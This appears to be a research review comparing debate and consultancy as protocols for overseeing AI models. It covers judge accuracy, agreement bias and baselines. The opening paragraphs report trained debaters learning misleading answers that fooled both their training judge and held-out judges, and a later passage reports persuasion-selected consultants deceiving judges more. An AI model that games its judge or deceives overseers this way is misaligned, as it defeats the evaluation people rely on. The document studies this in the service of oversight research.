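A held-out judge, which takes no part in training, can reveal when debaters are exploiting the judge that does. Arnesen's team used GPT-4o in this way and found that the consultants' skills were narrow. This check can fail, however, as the models that Liu's team trained with reasoning judges learned misleading answers that also fooled judges not used in their training. One of these models, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but judges may agree only because they share a weakness. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton's team suggests using a more powerful held-out judge instead, but has not yet tried this.

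Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment remains the direct test of updating the judge in debate. The judge became more accurate as it trained alongside the debaters, but the experiment did not compare these debaters with ones trained against a frozen judge, so it cannot show whether updating prevents hacking. Kenton's results give some reason to try updating, because the same model that struggled to persuade the frozen judge of the truth learned to classify solutions well when trained directly on correct labels. Kenton's team expects debate to scale better than continual updating, since the critic improves along with the model it criticises.

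In Arnesen's experiment, a quotation checker showed the judge which quotations were genuine, and debaters learned to quote more. The team did not train debaters without the checker, so its contribution is unknown. In Kenton's mathematics debates, critics facing the weakened judge often misquoted the solution, which simple text matching could have caught. A calculator might also have helped the judge with false claims about arithmetic. These tools have not been tested as defences during debate training.

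Kenton's team averaged eight verdicts for each solution, but all eight came from the same model, and the baseline still hacked the judge. None of these training experiments combined verdicts from different models. A first test could use the mathematics problems, training one group of debaters on the average verdict of three different models and another on the average of three verdicts from one model. Checking both groups against the answer key would show which stays accurate for longer.

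## How judge design changes debate's lead over consultancy

Experimenters often report debate's benefit as its lead over consultancy, which is judge accuracy in debate minus judge accuracy in consultancy. The lead can grow because judges do better in debate or because they do worse in consultancy. Several judge design choices mainly affect accuracy in consultancy, so they can change the lead a great deal while barely changing accuracy in debate.

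### How trust in the consultant widens the lead

Consultancy accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy with honest consultants, who must defend the correct answer, and with dishonest ones, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. A judge who is right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 40% with dishonest ones would average 67.5%. This judge learns something from the speeches, since it accepts 95% of honest consultants but only 60% of dishonest ones. It would score higher if it were less willing to agree in general.

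How much higher depends on how this agreement bias works. A simple assumption is that it multiplies the judge's odds of agreeing by the same number for every consultant. An accuracy of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and 40% means odds of 2 to 3. The bias raises the odds of being right with honest consultants and lowers the odds with dishonest ones by the same factor. Without it, both would equal their geometric mean:

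odds without bias = √(19 × 2/3) ≈ 3.6

Odds of 3.6 to 1 correspond to 78%, so agreement bias costs this judge more than ten points.

In a debate, the bias favours both debaters equally, so it cancels out. The next table describes a judge who, without any bias, would be right 80% of the time under either protocol.

| Odds of agreeing with a consultant | Right with honest consultants | Right with dishonest consultants | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
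|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Multiplied by 4 | 94% | 50% | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| Multiplied by 16 | 98% | 20% | 59% | 80% | 21 points |
| Always agrees | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

Debate does no better in the bottom row than in the top row. Too much suspicion is just as harmful, since a judge whose odds of agreeing were divided by 4 would also score 72%.

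Sycophancy is only one source of agreement bias. A judge who has heard evidence for only one answer has reason to lean towards it, even without being sycophantic.

### The measured pairs

| Experiment | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and consultants | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters and consultants | People | 78% | 80% | −2 points (not significant) |
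| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with mainstream views | 71.1% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | People with sceptical views | 69.0% | 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |

Debate's largest lead over consultancy, 22 points, came with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge in Khan's experiment, because consultancy helped that judge so little. Compared with answering without any arguments, debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both GPT-4-Turbo and human judges. Consultancy raised it by only 6 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 18 for people, so debate's lead was 12 points larger with the model.

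In Rahman's experiment, the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges similarly differed by about two points in debate and more than eight in consultancy. The session counts imply that mainstream judges sided with the consultant 78% of the time, compared with 67% for sceptical judges. A Qwen2.5-7B judge in the same study was right in 70.7% of debates, close to the 70.1% for human judges, but its accuracy was 19 points higher in debate than in consultancy.

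Michael's two pairs of results differ because of who was arguing. With people in place of GPT-4, judges' accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges. They were right in 87% of consultancies where it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% where it defended the correct one. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 lied badly enough for judges to notice, but never fully removed their doubts when it was honest.

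The odds calculation gives a rough idea of how much of each lead comes from agreement bias.

| Experiment | Right with honest consultants | Right with dishonest consultants | Consultancy, measured | Consultancy, bias removed | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | about 88% | 60% | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | 74% | 87% | 80% | 81% | 78% |
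| Rahman and colleagues, all human judges | 84% | 37% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judge | about 94% | about 14% | 54% | 61% | 76% |

The 88% assumes that honest and dishonest consultants were equally common. The last row relies on Arnesen and colleagues' remark that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge that agrees exactly 90% of the time can be right in at most 60% of consultancies.

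In the three experiments where debate was ahead, removing agreement bias reduces debate's lead by roughly a third. The estimate depends on the assumption about odds, and another model of the bias would give different numbers, but it suggests that the bias accounts for only part of the lead.

### Leads on other kinds of question

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy on all three of their task types: hidden text, nothing hidden, and text with images. Debate compared much less favourably with a naive judge, which answers alone. When text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = .037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. On questions with images, debate and the naive judge did not differ significantly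 (p = .11).

On questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 therefore lost accuracy when it read a debate, and lost more when it dealt with a consultant. Debate led consultancy here only because it lowered accuracy less.

Consultancy also failed to help human judges in two experiments, which made it an easy baseline to beat. The judges' accuracy fell slightly in Rahman's study and did not improve in the later study by Carro and colleagues.

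### Taking the lead apart

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears both sides, hears them together, and hears each side answer the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences in 2024 by adding ensembled and double consultancy, and used the judge they had fine-tuned to reduce sycophancy. They also split the questions by whether their debater model chose to defend the correct answer before it was trained to win debates. It did so on 66% of the questions, which are labelled easy in the table.

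| Protocol | What the judge reads | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each consultant separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both debaters, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

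The increase from 68% to 72% comes from consulting both sides, even if the judge never compares their speeches. Suppose one consultant brings the judge to 80% confidence in answer A, which is correct, and another brings it to 65% confidence in answer B. Single consultancy counts one right verdict and one wrong one. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's confidence in A, (80 + 35) / 2 = 57.5%, and so picks the correct answer. The judge's general readiness to agree no longer matters, because it raises both the 80% and the 65%. Averaging also helps when one side has strong evidence and the other has little.

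Double consultancy uses the same speeches but shows them to the judge together, which added three points. The judge can then compare the two sides' quotations. If one consultant says a conversation happened on a hike and the other says it happened at dinner, the judge can see the conflict even though neither consultant mentions it.

Debate added the last two points. Debaters can answer each other, but they were also rewarded in training for beating an opponent instead of for persuading a judge alone. A one-turn version of the experiment helps separate these causes. Nobody can reply in it, so the judge of a debate reads the same kind of transcript as the judge of a double consultancy. Judges were equally accurate under both protocols at the start of training. In the second half, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, and the difference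 was significant for all but the final consultant. Training against an opponent can therefore improve speeches that contain no rebuttal.

For these models, showing the judge both sides mattered more than letting the sides rebut each other. Seven of the nine points of debate's lead over consultancy appeared without either side answering the other, and training may explain part of the remaining two. The judge was also as accurate after one turn as after two.

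The results by difficulty complicate this conclusion. Debate led single consultancy by 9.0 points on both easy and hard questions, but for different reasons.

| Step | Gain on easy questions | Gain on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging two separate consultancies | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Showing both consultants together | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Replacing consultants with debaters | 0.3 points | 3.7 points |

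Double consultancy was nearly as good as debate on easy questions, but on hard ones the debaters supplied the largest share of the gain. Debate is meant for hard questions, so the overall average may understate what opposition contributes. Arnesen's team does not report whether the difference between the two columns is statistically reliable. The debaters were based on an 8-billion-parameter model, and stronger ones might write rebuttals that affect the verdict more.

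Elasky and colleagues add evidence from 2026 that extra speeches are not enough. They found that replies after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. They also tested a second independent consultant, partly to match the computation that debate uses. On code, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, which was not significant, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller Qwen3-4B (p = .003). Unlike the second consultant in Arnesen's experiment, this one did not have to defend an opposing answer, and it gave the judge more advocacy without an independent check on the proposed solution.

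### Which choices move which score

The table lists the effects of judge design on each protocol. A comparison is controlled if the experimenters changed the feature being tested and kept the models and questions the same. The table gives only the direction of an effect when the study doesn't report its size.

| Choice about the judge | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
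| Stronger judge model (Khan and colleagues) | Clear rise | Little change | Wider | Yes, with identical transcripts |
| Checked quotations added to prose (Khan and colleagues) | Rise | Rise | No clear change | Yes, though the speeches were new |
| Judge fine-tuned on human verdicts (Arnesen and colleagues, compared with Khan and colleagues) | 76% → 77% | 54% → 68% | 22 → 9 points | No, debaters and questions differed |
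| Simpler judge prompt (Elasky and colleagues) | Almost no change | Rise | 14.0 → 7.3 points of macro-F1 | Yes |
| Up to six rounds (Khan and colleagues) | Level for GPT-4-Turbo, fall for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Rise | Narrower | Yes |
| One round instead of three (Kenton and colleagues) | No significant change | No significant change | No clear change | Yes |
| Questions from a human judge (Khan and colleagues) | No change | No significant change compared with questions from a model | No clear change | Only for debate, since every consultancy included questions |
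| Majority of three model votes (Khan and colleagues) | About +4 points | Up to −0.5 points | About 4 points wider | Yes |
| Pooled human verdicts, weighted by confidence (Khan and colleagues) | +7 to +10 points | Rise of up to 10 points | Debate still ahead | Yes, using the same verdicts |

Debate's lead over consultancy narrows when a change makes the judge less inclined to accept a consultant's case. Fine-tuning probably does this, and extra rounds of consultancy may too, because repeated questions seem to reduce the judge's sycophancy. The effect is especially clear in the prompt comparison, where consultancy scored higher with the simpler prompt and debate scored the same. A reader who saw only the two leads could wrongly conclude that the simpler prompt had made debate worse.

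Debate's lead over consultancy widens when a change helps the judge compare arguments but doesn't reduce its tendency to agree with the consultant. A stronger model can tell good arguments from bad ones, but if it still accepts the consultant's answer nine times in ten, its consultancy score can't rise much. Repeated votes remove some of the judge's random mistakes in debate, but they don't correct a consistent habit of agreeing in consultancy.

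The fine-tuning row has the largest numbers but the weakest control. Fine-tuning improved the accuracy of Arnesen's judge under both protocols, but we can't tell from this how much of the drop from 22 points to 9 is due to the judge.

### Is single consultancy a fair baseline?

One argument for it is realism. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that when a model is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer, which has the structure of consultancy. That person has no opponent to challenge the answer and may not know what evidence is missing. People also show agreement bias. In Rahman's experiment, they sided with the consultant in 73% of sessions, about the same as the 72% that Arnesen's team measured for GPT-4-Turbo before fine-tuning. Correcting the bias in a model judge makes the baseline harder for debate to beat, but perhaps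 less like ordinary use.

Even the requirement that consultants lie half the time can be defended. Every debate also has one side arguing for a false answer, so judges hear equal amounts of honest and dishonest argument under both protocols. Current models may be poor liars only because their developers trained them to be honest. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive speeches, consultants defending incorrect answers improved more than those defending correct ones, and judge accuracy fell, whereas the same kind of selection raised accuracy in debate. A baseline that relies on the consultant's honesty could therefore look safe today but fail once training rewards persuasion.

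The argument against using single consultancy as a baseline is that it gives debate too many advantages at once. To test whether rebuttal helps, the baseline should also let the judge hear both sides, as double consultancy does. In Arnesen's results, debate led single consultancy by nine points, but double consultancy could supply seven of them. Supporters of debate can reply that double consultancy is already most of a debate, since it sets two advocates against each other. That is a reasonable defence of using opposing advocates, but it gives up the claim that debate works mainly because each side exposes the other's lies.

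A further objection is that real models are not wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen, and accuracy becomes:

open consultancy accuracy = p × accuracy when the consultant is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when it is wrong

Here p is the share of questions on which the consultant chooses the correct answer. For Kenton's consultant, p was 88% on questions with a hidden text, 84% with nothing hidden and 71% with images. The next table applies the 88% and 71% rates to three judges, assuming that their accuracy with each kind of consultant stays the same.

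| Judge | Consultant right half the time | Consultant right 71% of the time | Consultant right 88% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 50% | 71% | 88% |
| Right 95% of the time with honest consultants, 40% with dishonest ones | 67.5% | 79% | 88% |
| The same judge without agreement bias | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Agreement bias lowers accuracy in ordinary consultancy but can raise it in open consultancy. The choice of baseline therefore affects which judges look good.

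This helps explain why debate's lead disappeared when Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. But judges noticed much more often in debate when the model had chosen the wrong answer, though they also doubted more of its correct answers. A judge who always agrees would reward every mistake the model makes, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to which protocol gives the safer training signal.

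Experimenters in 2025 and 2026 have used both assigned and open consultancy as baselines. The teams led by Rahman and Carro kept single consultancy with an assigned answer, and both recorded the judge's answer beforehand. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people overseeing models, used only open consultancy as its baseline, then added simple interventions to it. It also cites a 2025 critique of assigned consultancy, which proposed measuring how strongly a protocol rewards truth over deception.

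Elasky and colleagues chose open consultancy so that forced lying would not weaken the baseline, and added a version in which the judge sees the solution without any speech defending it. That version is the closest to how developers already use a language model to grade answers. The baseline judge in Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiment also read an undefended solution. Since this kind of baseline has no consultant, debate's lead over it cannot come from a persuasive consultant misleading the judge.

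If experiments reported judges' accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants, readers could compare debate with a consultant of any reliability. In Rahman's experiment, consultancy judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong, while debate judges were right 70% of the time. If those figures stayed fixed, consultancy would have produced more accurate verdicts than debate when the consultant chose correctly on more than about 70% of claims. For the human consultants in Michael's experiment, that threshold is about 86%. Both thresholds are probably too low, because Kenton's team found that judges were worse at catching mistakes a consultant had chosen for itself than wrong answers the experimenter had assigned. The team suspects that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average.
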